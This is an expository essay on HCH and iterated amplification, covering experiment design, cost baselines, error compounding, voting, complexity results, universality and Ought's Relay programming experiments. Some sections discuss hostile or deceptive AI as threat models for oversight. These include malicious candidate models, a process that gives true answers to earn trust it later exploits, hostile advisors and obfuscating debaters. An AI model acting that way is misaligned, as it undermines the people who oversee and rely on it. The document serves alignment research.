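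### How well a stand-in predicts one person

When a model replaces some of the workers, experimenters can give the model and the person it replaces the same questions, and use the person's answers as the answer key.

A stand-in that knows more than the person it copies does badly on this test. In the table above, predicting the true answer with full confidence gave errors of 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than guessing 50% every time. People are often unsure or mistaken, and a faithful copy has to be unsure or mistaken on the same questions. An experimenter who wants the best answers would prefer the more knowledgeable model, so fidelity and performance can conflict.

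A model may also score well without imitating any particular person. The regression did well without any information about whose judgment it was predicting, so it had learned how people in general respond to a question. To show that a model imitates Hugh in particular, experimenters would need to find that it predicts his answers better than other people's. They would also need to ask Hugh some questions twice, some weeks apart, because his own consistency limits how often a model can be expected to match his answers.

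Finally, an average over ordinary questions can hide rare failures. A stand-in might copy Hugh perfectly on arithmetic but badly on the few questions where he would have noticed something was wrong. Small errors at each node may also add up or cancel out over a large tree, and testing single answers doesn't show which happens.

### Kinds of competitiveness

A tree could pass all of these checks and still be a poor way to get work done. Hubinger divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build the system without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

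Hubinger expected training for iterated amplification by imitation to be competitive on highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not on fine motor control, because imitating human language teaches little about moving a hand. Performance depends on how well people break tasks into parts, but he pointed out that only those who supply the training data have to be good at this, and they may have had a lot of practice. An experiment with untrained volunteers could therefore make the method look worse than it is.

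Daniel Kokotajlo drew a different distinction, between date-competitiveness and resource-competitiveness, in a footnote to *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. A safe method is date-competitive if it arrives at the same time as the unsafe one, even if it costs far more. It is resource-competitive if it costs about the same, even if nobody knows how to build it until some dangerous years have passed. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), he later split off performance as a third kind. He rated iterated amplification as decent on date and weaker on cost and performance, though he called these ratings "mere hot takes".

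How much each kind of competitiveness matters depends on the situation. If the first sufficiently capable system improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, a rival that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, a delay matters little and cost matters a lot.

These categories overlap, since a team can often improve performance with more training. Experiments with human trees mostly provide evidence about performance and the cost of running the tree. They cannot determine how much it would cost, or how long it would take, to train a model to replace the tree.

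### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose a team has 100 questions about long contracts, none of which anyone could read in 15 minutes. Its tree uses 40 turns of 15 minutes on each question, or ten hours in total, and pays $20 an hour. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Who answers | Cost per question | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, 15 minutes | $5 | 40% |
| One person, ten hours | $200 | 60% |
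| The tree, 40 turns | $200 | 66% |
| An expert, two hours | $200 | 80% |
| The best current model | $5 | 90% |

The tree easily beats a person with 15 minutes, but it costs 40 times as much. It scores six points higher than one person with the same total hours, 14 points lower than the expert, and 24 points lower than a model that costs a fortieth as much as the tree.

The person with ten hours is the right comparison for testing the factored cognition hypothesis, because only the way the hours are divided differs. Losing to the model does not count against the hypothesis. The expert is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise hire a lawyer to get a reliable reading of a contract. Anyone deciding what to use today has to include the model in the comparison, and will probably choose it.

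In late 2026 that model might be OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a test of professional work, in which Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task. The scores are not perfectly comparable, because Astra's covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. Still, a 20-fold difference in cost between two leading models shows that any comparison with "the best current model" has to state what the model costs as well as which model it is.

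People are unlikely to beat AI on price. Redwood Research looked at how long a task AI can complete for a fraction of what a human would cost, measuring length by the time the task takes a human. Even when the AI could spend at most 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task it could complete doubled about every three months.

The model baseline also improves while an experiment is running. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied a site of mathematical programming puzzles that relay experiments with human programmers have also used. By April 2026, the best model could solve half of the puzzles that take strong human solvers about 4.3 hours, and this solving time had been doubling roughly every 75 days. If the trend continued, it would grow about fivefold during a six-month study.

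Their human baseline also shows that the result depends on which people the experimenters pick. They used the five fastest recorded solvers of each puzzle, because the site counts time from publication and slower solvers may have started late. A wider group of strong solvers would probably take longer, so the same model would appear to match more hours of human work.

### How the budget changes it

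A single comparison can also mislead because the winner may depend on how much each side spends. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. It estimated this for a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two regular contributors described working about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR gave six AI agents the same problem, spent more than $10,000, and found horizons between $0 and about $3,000. The best agents were better value than people at $1,000 but worse value at $10,000.

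Supporters of factored cognition should expect the opposite pattern from a tree. It loses to one person on small budgets because workers spend much of their time writing and reading notes. On large budgets, one person eventually runs out of ideas or energy, while a tree can keep adding workers. The most informative result would be the budget, if there is one, at which the tree overtakes the person. Finding it requires testing more than one tree size.

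Equal budgets are hard to arrange. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the others none. But the researchers had entered prices for Astra that were about half the real ones, so the attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Many published results do not state a limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes a table of reported scores in which most of the entries for token, turn and time limits are blank.

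Failed attempts cost money too. Holmes and Schmitt divide all the text a model generates on a puzzle, including its failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. They found that a typical failed attempt used about 2.5 times as much text as a typical success, so counting only the successes would make the models look much cheaper than they are. The equivalent in a tree is an unused branch that someone had started.

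### The share of the gap recovered

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, since a gain of ten points may be trivial on one and impressive on another. A common remedy is to ask how far help moves people from their unassisted level towards an expert's:

share recovered = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

A result of 0 means the help made no difference, and 1 means it closed the gap completely. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

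In the contract example, the tree is the assistance. Compared with one person who has 15 minutes, it recovers (66 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 65% of the gap. Compared with one person who has ten hours, it recovers (66 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 30%. The 65% combines the benefit of using 40 times as much labour with the benefit of organising that labour as a tree, and the 30% isolates the second benefit.

Even these figures are imprecise. If we treat the scores as independent, 100 questions per condition give a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 93% around the 65%. The six-point lead over the ten-hour person is smaller than its standard error of about seven points, so it could easily be due to chance. The formula also becomes unstable when experts barely outperform everyone else. If the expert had scored 42%, one extra correct answer would have moved the result by 50 percentage points.

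### What a good experiment would include

A human tree experiment can avoid most of these problems if its designers settle a few things before it begins:

- **Baseline:** The main comparison is one person from the same pool with the same total hours. The results also give scores for an expert and for the best available model, with its version and the date.
- **Equal cost:** Every condition has the same budget in dollars. The count includes abandoned branches, paid waiting time and any help from the experimenters, and someone checks it against the actual bills.
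- **Several tree sizes:** The same kinds of task go to trees of, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 turns, with different workers each time so that nobody has seen the answer. Workers know the budget beforehand, because, as METR (2026) notes in a survey of ways to measure ability, people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's.
- **Parameters fixed in advance:** The team writes down the length of a turn, what workers may see and look up, whether they may use AI, when the tree stops and how it will score the answers.
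- **Held-out tasks:** Nobody who wrote the instructions has seen the test questions, and extra time clearly improves people's answers to questions of that kind. If the team tries several designs and picks the best, it tests that one again on fresh questions. When METR re-ran the programs that its two oldest agents had produced, their apparent improvements disappeared.

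## What theory says about the gap between a finite tree and the ideal

Experimenters have to compare a tree with proxies for HCH, but theorists can start from the definition of HCH and ask how a finite tree, or a tree of imperfect imitations, differs from the ideal. One difficulty is that the definition may not describe a single ideal.

### Several solutions to one equation

The equation that defines HCH, M(Q) = H(Q, M), can have several solutions when questions loop. Suppose Hugh receives a yes-or-no question, puts the same question to the machine and repeats its answer. The equation then holds whether the machine answers yes or no, because Hugh always gives the same answer as the machine. If Hugh instead always reverses the machine's answer, no fixed answer satisfies the equation.

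In a finite tree, someone at the bottom runs out of budget and has to answer alone. If everyone above repeats that answer, the tree returns whatever Hugh would have guessed unaided. If each person instead reverses the answer they receive, the final answer flips with every added level, so it never settles as the budget grows.

A trained model has no bottom level. In iterated amplification, if the model's early guess on a looping question is yes, Hugh also answers yes when assisted by the model, so training leaves the guess unchanged.

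In the comments on Christiano's essay, cousin_it imagined a worse solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into answering with the same text. If Hugh consults the machine on every question, a machine that always returns this text satisfies the equation. Christiano replied that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer". Richard Kennaway's condition, that every question must be smaller than the one above it, removes the extra solutions, so the brainwashing text could appear only if some worker wrote it.

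### Accurate about each answer, wrong about the total

Even when HCH has only one solution, a tree of predicted people can behave differently from a tree of real people. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, worked out why in 2016.

She first considered how an AI could predict a single answer. The AI has K candidate models of a person and doesn't know which to trust. On each question, it either makes a prediction or reports that it can't tell and looks at the person's real answer, which counts against some of the candidates. If one candidate is correct, every prediction the AI makes is within a small distance ε of that candidate's. The AI needs to look at roughly K/ε² real answers, or about 40,000 for 100 candidates and an ε of 0.05.

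Then she asked what happens when a computation combines answers. Suppose Hugh will answer 0 to one of two questions, a and b, and 1 to the other, but the AI can't tell which way round. Its best prediction for each question alone is a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 1. The true sum H(a) + H(b) is always 1. Adding two independent predictions gives:

| Sum | Real Hugh | Two independent predictions |
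| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each prediction is as good as the AI's evidence allows, yet the sum is wrong half the time.

The obvious remedy, having the candidates predict all of Hugh's answers jointly, is hard to check, because a candidate that gets each answer right but the relationships among them wrong will pass any test that asks one question at a time. Tests that ask several questions at once take more resources, and a large tree depends on relationships among far too many answers to test. Taylor gave up on predicting large computations this way. Her result explains why HCHᴾ is easier to build than P's prediction of HCH.

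A tree of imitations is therefore a different procedure from HCH. Taylor described it as a collaboration among clones of a person, where the AI samples each clone's personality separately based on its uncertainty about that person. If the AI assigns a 70% chance to the person's favourite colour being blue and a 30% chance to it being red, two clones will disagree about it 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). She still thought such a tree could be useful, since the clones would differ only slightly if the AI had little uncertainty about the person, and Christiano agreed.

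This problem is worse when the workers in the tree are different people. When two branches evaluate a transit system, one worker may assume that low cost matters most and another that quiet does. Both assumptions are reasonable, but no single person would have produced the combined answer.

Taylor later also came to doubt the starting assumption about single answers, calling it "pretty sketchy". It requires candidates that make the best possible use of their evidence, which nothing with limited computing power can do. A malicious candidate could concentrate its computing on a subset of questions, do very well on them and get the honest candidates eliminated. As a partial safeguard against rare bad answers, Christiano had suggested giving each answer the lowest probability that any credible candidate assigns to it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one candidate predicts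 sabotage 1% of the time but another credible candidate rules it out, sabotage gets a probability of zero. This safeguard fails if the honest candidates have already been eliminated.

### How errors grow

Ordinary mistakes are easier to analyse. A tree with four levels, in which everyone above the bottom asks ten subquestions, has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. Suppose that each worker is right 99% of the time and that the final answer is right only if all of them are. The chance of success is

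0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.000014

or about one in 70,000. For the tree to succeed nine times in ten, each worker could make only one mistake in about 10,500 turns.

A simple remedy is to put every question to several workers and take the majority answer. With three workers per question, at least two have to make the same mistake to cause an error, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

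| Workers per question | Total turns | Majority wrong on one question | Whole tree right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,111 | 1% | 0.0014% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 0.03% | 72% |
| 5 | 5,555 | 0.001% | 99% |

The price rises slowly with size. Thirteen workers per question would give even the ten-level tree, with its 1.1 billion nodes, a 98% chance of being right throughout. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) includes a general version of this result for a chain of n dependent steps. If each step has at most A wrong answers, and the right answer is more probable than any of them by a margin γ, then the overall chance of failure is at most δ when the number of votes per step is at least

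2 ln(An/δ) / γ²

The number of steps appears only inside the logarithm, so a much longer computation needs only a few more votes per step. The margin matters far more. For 1,111 steps, one possible wrong answer and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 25 votes per step if workers are right 99% of the time and 2,324 if they are right 55% of the time. If workers are usually wrong, voting lowers accuracy. When each worker is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

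Votes also have to be comparable. Two people who multiply correctly will write the same number, but two good plans for spending $100,000 will hardly ever match. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) deals with this by separating failures where nobody proposes a good next step from failures where somebody does but the selector picks another. Asking for more proposals reduces the first kind, as long as the workers sometimes propose a good step. Repeating the comparison reduces the second, even if the selector is only slightly better than chance. With a selector that picks the better of two options 60% of the time, the paper's bound requires about 470 comparisons to bring the second kind of failure below one in 11,000, roughly what a tree of 1,111 steps needs.

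*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between checking the same answer repeatedly and collecting new answers until one passes. Its theorem shows that after N independent checks of the same answer, the majority's error is at most e^(−N/18), so 83 checks bring it below 1%. This guarantee doesn't cover collecting new answers. If a false answer has a small chance of passing, someone who submits enough false answers will eventually get one through.

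### Reliability amplification

Christiano had worried about this growth of errors in 2016, but mainly about more serious errors, in which a worker stops trying to help and acts against the person's interests. If each decision has a 1% chance of going wrong in this way and a combined decision depends on ten of them, the combined decision goes wrong about 10% of the time. Another round of amplification raises the failure rate further. He called the task of building a more reliable worker out of several that usually behave well "reliability amplification".

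He suggested drawing three workers, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. The workers then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. With a 1% failure rate, two or more of the three workers are bad only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the two good workers can't recognise a bad proposal, the system picks it in a third of those cases, so the failure rate is still about 1%. If they always recognise it, the rate falls to 0.03%. Recognising bad proposals any better than chance lowers the failure rate somewhat.

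This is harder than ordinary voting in several ways:

- **Many good answers:** Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each worker picks at random, and workers with good answers can't recognise one another's. Then no vote can reduce the error below 1%.
- **Long plans:** Choosing one worker's first step commits the group to that worker's plan. If that worker later fails, the others may not know how to continue, so the group needs a shared plan that any of them could carry on.
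- **Unequal ability:** Two ordinary people can't reliably outvote a malicious superintelligence that is talking to them. Even when it can't win outright, it can tip the choice between their two proposals towards the one with a flaw they have missed.
- **Time:** Workers who have to criticise one another's proposals have less time to think about their own.

Reliability amplification therefore makes the system less capable, while capability amplification makes it less reliable. Christiano worked out when a combination of the two improves both. Say that one round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, and that one round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the failure rate by R. The system gains on both counts if

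Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, if R′ is 10 and R is 100, one round of the second kind makes up for two of the first, so the scheme works as long as Δ is less than twice Δ′. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but not certain. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for human workers.

### Errors that workers share

All the figures for voting assume that workers make mistakes independently. Neither voting nor averaging removes errors that workers share, and copies of one person are about the worst case for this.

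Even a little shared error matters. If everybody makes the same mistake on one question in a thousand, the chance that a tree of 1,111 questions contains no such question is 0.999¹¹¹¹, or 33%, and adding more votes cannot raise it. Using different people helps only if they make different mistakes. Real judges disagree with one another, so some of their errors are independent, but people with a similar education share many misconceptions.

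Christiano made the same point about motives in *Universality and security amplification*. He supposed that one day in every million, a copy of him might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In the ten-level tree, that would happen about 1,100 times. A group of copies could plausibly reduce the rate to one day in a billion, since two copies would rarely have the urge at once. But some situations could corrupt every copy that meets them, and a group would not protect against those. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. It models the underlying computation as a tree with human answers at the bottom, so its concern applies to HCH as well.

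### Decompositions that can survive mistakes

The assumption that every answer must be right is too strict for many problems. If a tree averages 1,000 independent estimates of a city's traffic, ten bad ones barely change the result, whereas one wrong answer is enough to make the multiplication tree fail. The damage from errors depends on how the workers split up the question as well as on how reliable they are.

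*How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), a theory paper about debate, makes this idea precise for computations that consult an oracle, which may be a person. It calls a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. For robust computations, a single AI can prove the result to a verifier without a second AI arguing against it.

A deliberately misleading decomposition is a harder case. In recursive debate, one AI splits its argument into subclaims, and its opponent picks one to challenge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one, even though both sides know there is a flaw somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in an earlier debate experiment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues,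 2025) has the opponent assign a probability to each subclaim instead of finding the flaw. The first debater must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the opponent wins.

This protects the judge from bad arguments but also means rejecting some good ones. An honest debater can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument that needs 1,111 independent subclaims to be true is unstable, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% drops the probability of the conclusion to 33%. Coauthors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability, and corrected it by considering each subclaim's probability on its own instead of given the others. The corrected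 theorem is about debates, but it also offers useful guidance for designing a human tree, where workers should prefer decompositions in which several independent lines of evidence support the answer.

### What the complexity results show

Suppose nobody makes mistakes and the tree can be as large as it likes. What could it solve then? In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) compared several proposals by the hardest class of problems that each can provably reach. He soon improved some of the results in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*:

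| Procedure | Class reached | Problems in that class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating one person | P | A program can solve them in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length |
| Debate | PSPACE | A program can solve them with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| Weak HCH | EXP | A program can solve them in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | Some program always finishes with the right answer |

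These are lower bounds, so a procedure might solve harder problems than its row indicates. They assume that the human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that training makes the model perfect, and that the human can use the model freely during training.

In the proofs, workers simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell at a time on a long tape. In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each worker carried out one step and passed the whole tape to the next worker. The tape had to fit into a message, so that proof reached only PSPACE.

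In the improved proof, workers ask about one small part of the computation at a time instead of sending the whole tape. To find the machine's state after step 1,000,000, a worker asks for its state after step 999,999, along with the contents of the cell it was reading and the cells on either side. Each of those questions leads to two or three more about the step before. The questions stay short even when the computation is exponentially long, because 100 digits are enough to number 10^100 steps. Strong HCH removes the remaining limit by letting workers pass a pointer to the tape and open only the part they need.

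These trees are so large that the proofs have little bearing on any real organisation. For a machine that runs for just 1,000 steps, the improved method takes more than 10³⁰⁰ turns if nobody saves answers, but about a million are enough if the system saves and reuses every answer. This difference doesn't affect the theorem, because HCH can use unlimited turns.

The idealised worker is just as far from a real one. In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader pointed out that he could solve a small instance of a problem thought to lie outside P but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows as questions get longer, whereas people have fixed limits. Another reader noted that printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whatever the question, is also in P, because a program that already contains the proof can print it immediately. The idealised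 human is assumed to have every such program. Real workers have to discover the method, and the factored cognition hypothesis is about whether they can.

A third objection was that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, no machine can behave the way these perfect models do, so an argument that the perfect model is safe doesn't carry over to anything we could build. The reply was that researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. Hubinger himself described the proofs as "something like analogies" that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory. That seems right. The proofs show that short messages and narrow views don't by themselves limit what a tree can compute, but they give no estimate of what 1,000 people could do in a month.

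More recent research has begun to measure how much work the human must do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define a debate's query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. A comparable measure for HCH would count the human turns needed to answer a question.

### Universality

Christiano asked whether some kinds of reasoning work even though no team of humans could understand them. If so, an AI that used such reasoning could reach conclusions that the tree overseeing it did not. His *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define when a question-answering system A is better informed than a simpler computation C.

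The definition has three parts. You find out what A believes by asking it. You attribute beliefs to C in any reasonable way. If a chess program sacrifices its queen, for example, you might infer that it believes the sacrifice leads to a win. Then you compare the two from the point of view of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

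𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The observer always trusts A, even after learning C's beliefs. If A estimates that a transit system will cost $2 billion and C estimates $3 billion, the observer expects it to cost $2 billion. A system is universal if it dominates every computation C in this way, given an amount of resources that depends on C's complexity.

Christiano hoped for results in which the dominating system is only moderately larger, such as max-HCH with a budget of kn dominating max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. A tree somewhat bigger than the system it oversees would then know whatever that system knew. If C proposed a computer design with a backdoor, and the observer had good reason to expect the attack to work, the tree would know about it too, though C could still succeed by luck.

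Christiano sketched how a tree might manage this. Suppose C searches for a set of axioms that correctly predicts past data, then uses them to answer new questions. Workers who can see the same data can check how well the axioms predict it, conclude that the axioms are probably true and follow the same deductions. This is harder when C uses a procedure that works for reasons nobody can state, because the workers then have to work out how the numbers inside it correspond to things in the world. Christiano worried much more about these opaque computations than about AIs that design other AIs by explicit reasoning.

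One weakness of the definition, which Christiano acknowledged, is that it depends on who the observer is, because a universal system has to know every fact that the observer knows. Universality is also in tension with safety. Christiano did not expect any of the idealised systems to be universal if the workers could receive arbitrary complex messages, since some messages would make a person behave badly. He wanted to restrict what workers see, but a worker who sees less also uses less of their knowledge.

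### The Ramanujan objection

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu gave a reason to doubt that HCH is universal. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for reaching deep results through apparently inexplicable insight, and a universal HCH should be able to match an AI that proves theorems the way he did. Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results by breaking them into explicit steps, but he saw no reason to think people could have found them that way.

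One reply was that the flashes of insight are exaggerated. In a well-known story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, in which the numbers below one house add up to the same total as the numbers above it. He said he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction. If the house is number m, the condition is

m(m − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − m(m + 1)/2

which simplifies to 2m² = n(n + 1), and then to (2n + 1)² − 8m² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. House 6 of 8 works, as does house 204 of 288. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection within a minute. The story about the taxi number 1729, which Ramanujan at once called the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways, has a similar explanation: he had already recorded the fact in a notebook. Bruce Berndt, who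 proved each of the 3,542 theorems in the early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step.

This weakens the example more than the objection. Ramanujan recognised Pell's equation because he had spent years on this kind of mathematics, and a worker with 15 minutes lacks that experience. Another critic of amplification imagined a tree of Euclids and doubted that it could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because in some areas of modern mathematics just reading the definitions would use up each copy's time. Such a tree could search through every possible proof, but one of the copies would eventually find a false proof persuasive enough to be passed up the tree.

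Christiano answered that a universal system may use an intuition simply because it works. The workers can ask how often the intuition has been right and trust it accordingly, without reproducing it. They have to understand more only when it also bears on matters that they can't check against past cases. The dangerous example is a process that gives true answers to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Its track record would be perfect, so the workers would find the problem only if they understood what goes on inside it.

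A commenter on Zhu's post argued that understanding an opaque program could take far more than a fixed multiple of the effort of running it, perhaps because it required new theory. If so, no constant k would be large enough. Another commenter suggested that a tree could reject any computation it fails to understand within its budget. This would be safer, but a rival who accepted such computations would have a more capable system.

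### Advice from a slightly smarter machine

Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed a different way of making a person more capable in 2025. Their plan, *Alignment Proposal*, has the subtitle "Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation". Wyeth wrote that it owed a lot to HCH and iterated amplification, but he considered those approaches "highly unstable and doomed". In his version the extra capability comes from an AI advisor slightly smarter than the person, instead of from many copies:

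1. A person whose values we endorse takes the role of principal.
2. Developers train an advisor a little smarter than the principal.
3. The two communicate under a strict protocol, which should ensure that the principal can expect no harm from any advice it allows.
4. A model learns to imitate the pair and becomes the next principal.

The protocol has to work even if the advisor is hostile. Wyeth's first example offers the principal a choice between $6 and a gamble. The gamble picks one of ten numbers at random and pays $10 if the solution to a hard calculation for that number has a 1 in a certain binary digit. The principal can check a solution but can't find one. If the advisor supplies seven solutions that pay out, the gamble is worth at least $7, and the principal should take it. If the advisor supplies only five, the gamble is guaranteed to be worth only $5, because a hostile advisor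 might have solved all ten and hidden the five that don't pay. The principal should then take the $6.

In the second example, the principal has good reason to believe that the other five calculations are too hard even for the advisor. The advisor therefore can't be hiding their solutions, so each of the five has an even chance of paying out. The gamble is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50, and the principal should accept. Knowing the limits of an advisor's computing power thus lets the principal use more of its advice.

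Voting offers no such protection, because it assumes that errors occur by chance, whereas a hostile advisor chooses its errors. But the examples are a long way from a working protocol, and Wyeth acknowledged that most of the mathematics remained to be done. He put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if developers did everything right. He later doubted that the plan was workable, because a language model can store the results of massive amounts of calculation during training, which makes it very hard to put a limit on what it can work out. This problem undermines the second example in particular. He still thought that the proposal might help theorists make progress on a simplified version of the alignment problem.

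Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected to the imitation step. He argued that imitation can capture what a person knows at one moment but not how that person learns over weeks and months, so the first imitation would already be much less capable than the original. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. A model could easily copy AlphaZero's play at a given strength, but Byrnes didn't believe that a model trained on records of AlphaZero improving up to grandmaster level could keep improving on its own. Wyeth replied that a good enough imitation of a human would also learn, because humans do.

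HCH depends less on the outcome of this argument, because each imitation in the tree only has to last one short turn. Learning that takes a person months would instead have to happen through notes and messages between the copies.

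## Experiments in which people did all the work

People can test on one another, without any AI, whether notes and messages can carry what one worker has learned to the next. Ought ran such experiments in 2018 and 2019. It began with programmers taking turns at the same puzzle, moved on to trees of questions about short texts, and ended with an experiment in which each person judged single steps of an argument.

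### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor of the main paper on iterated amplification, suggested the first experiment. Ben Goldhaber ran it with Ought from September to November 2018, using the Relay app with ten-minute turns. The puzzles came from Project Euler, the site that Holmes and Schmitt later used to compare people with AI models. Solving one takes a mathematical idea as well as a working program. An easy one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways:

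4 + 1, 3 + 2, 3 + 1 + 1, 2 + 2 + 1, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1

There are 190,569,291 for 100, too many for anyone to list. The solver has to find a rule for calculating the count for a large number from the counts for smaller ones, then write code that applies it.

The first player got a puzzle, an empty online document for notes and a code editor. Each later player got the same puzzle and whatever earlier players had left in the document and editor. A chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the Project Euler site checks automatically. Nobody had to write subquestions, but the time limit encouraged players to decompose the puzzle into smaller tasks. A player who needed most of the ten minutes just to understand a hard puzzle could contribute only by doing a smaller task that an earlier player had set out.

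In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Ought reported slightly lower totals at the time, 98 users and about 47 hours, but the same number of solved puzzles.

The 48 hours average out to 72 minutes per puzzle. The organisers thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The average chain therefore used about as much labour as a lone programmer would have, but nine in ten chains still had no answer. Dividing all 48 hours among the four solved puzzles gives 12 hours each, which is 8 to 36 times the expected solo time.

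These figures make the relay look worse than the evidence warrants, because the players did not spread their time evenly across the puzzles. By Ought's count, 25 puzzles received at least five turns. The other 15 received at most four turns, or 40 minutes, and a lone programmer who gave up after 40 minutes would have failed on many of them too. One puzzle took 41 turns, or nearly seven hours, and without it the average falls to about 63 minutes.

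The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than the usual way of working. They said "probably" because they had not timed anybody working alone under the same conditions. Most chains stopped before reaching an answer, so nobody knows how long they would have needed. Ought added that skill at Project Euler varies a lot, and that some of the volunteers could not have solved these puzzles by any method. People also needed several attempts to learn how to play. Newcomers tend to get as far as they can in their ten minutes, but the group does better if each player makes a small contribution and leaves the work in good order for the next.

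Scoring was all or nothing, which hides some of the progress. The puzzle A Scoop of Blancmange counts as a failure, although after 13 attempts the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. Seven people made a lot of progress on Empty Chairs, a math-heavy puzzle, but did not finish it.

### The bug that 41 players missed

The longest chain worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, where the task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that use every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by exactly one. The players' code built these numbers digit by digit and used a true-or-false marker for each of the ten digits to record whether it had appeared. One line wrongly marked the first digit as not yet used, and none of the 41 players fixed it. The organisers thought this line probably contributed to the chain's failure.

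The faulty code would leave out 9876543210, which qualifies, because the number's only 9 is at the start and the code would miss it. This is the only ten-digit number that qualifies, since the digits have to run down from 9 to 0 and a number cannot start with 0. A player who ran the program on ten-digit numbers alone would have got 0 instead of 1 and known at once that something was wrong.

So someone who thought of testing a small case could easily have detected the bug. Finding it by reading was hard, because a player had only ten minutes to understand both the puzzle and a long program. Ought thought three habits had helped: writing tests for each part, spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next person, and keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to do and which still needed to be made more concrete.

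One of the players later described much the same experience. The player could understand some puzzles and their current solutions quickly. Others came with a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but not what to do next, and reading it sometimes used up the entire turn. The player made the most progress when there was a clear next step. For example, one puzzle needed a fast primality test, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. But debugging often required understanding the whole solution.

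This is useful evidence about which work can be split. The primality test can be split off because whoever writes it needs no context. Nobody in Relay found a way to split up the search for a bug in someone else's code, and it may not be possible.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doubts the approach mainly because of how companies work, heard a bleaker account from a participant. In that account, the document was mostly useless. Players spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work until someone, supposedly usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone in a single turn.

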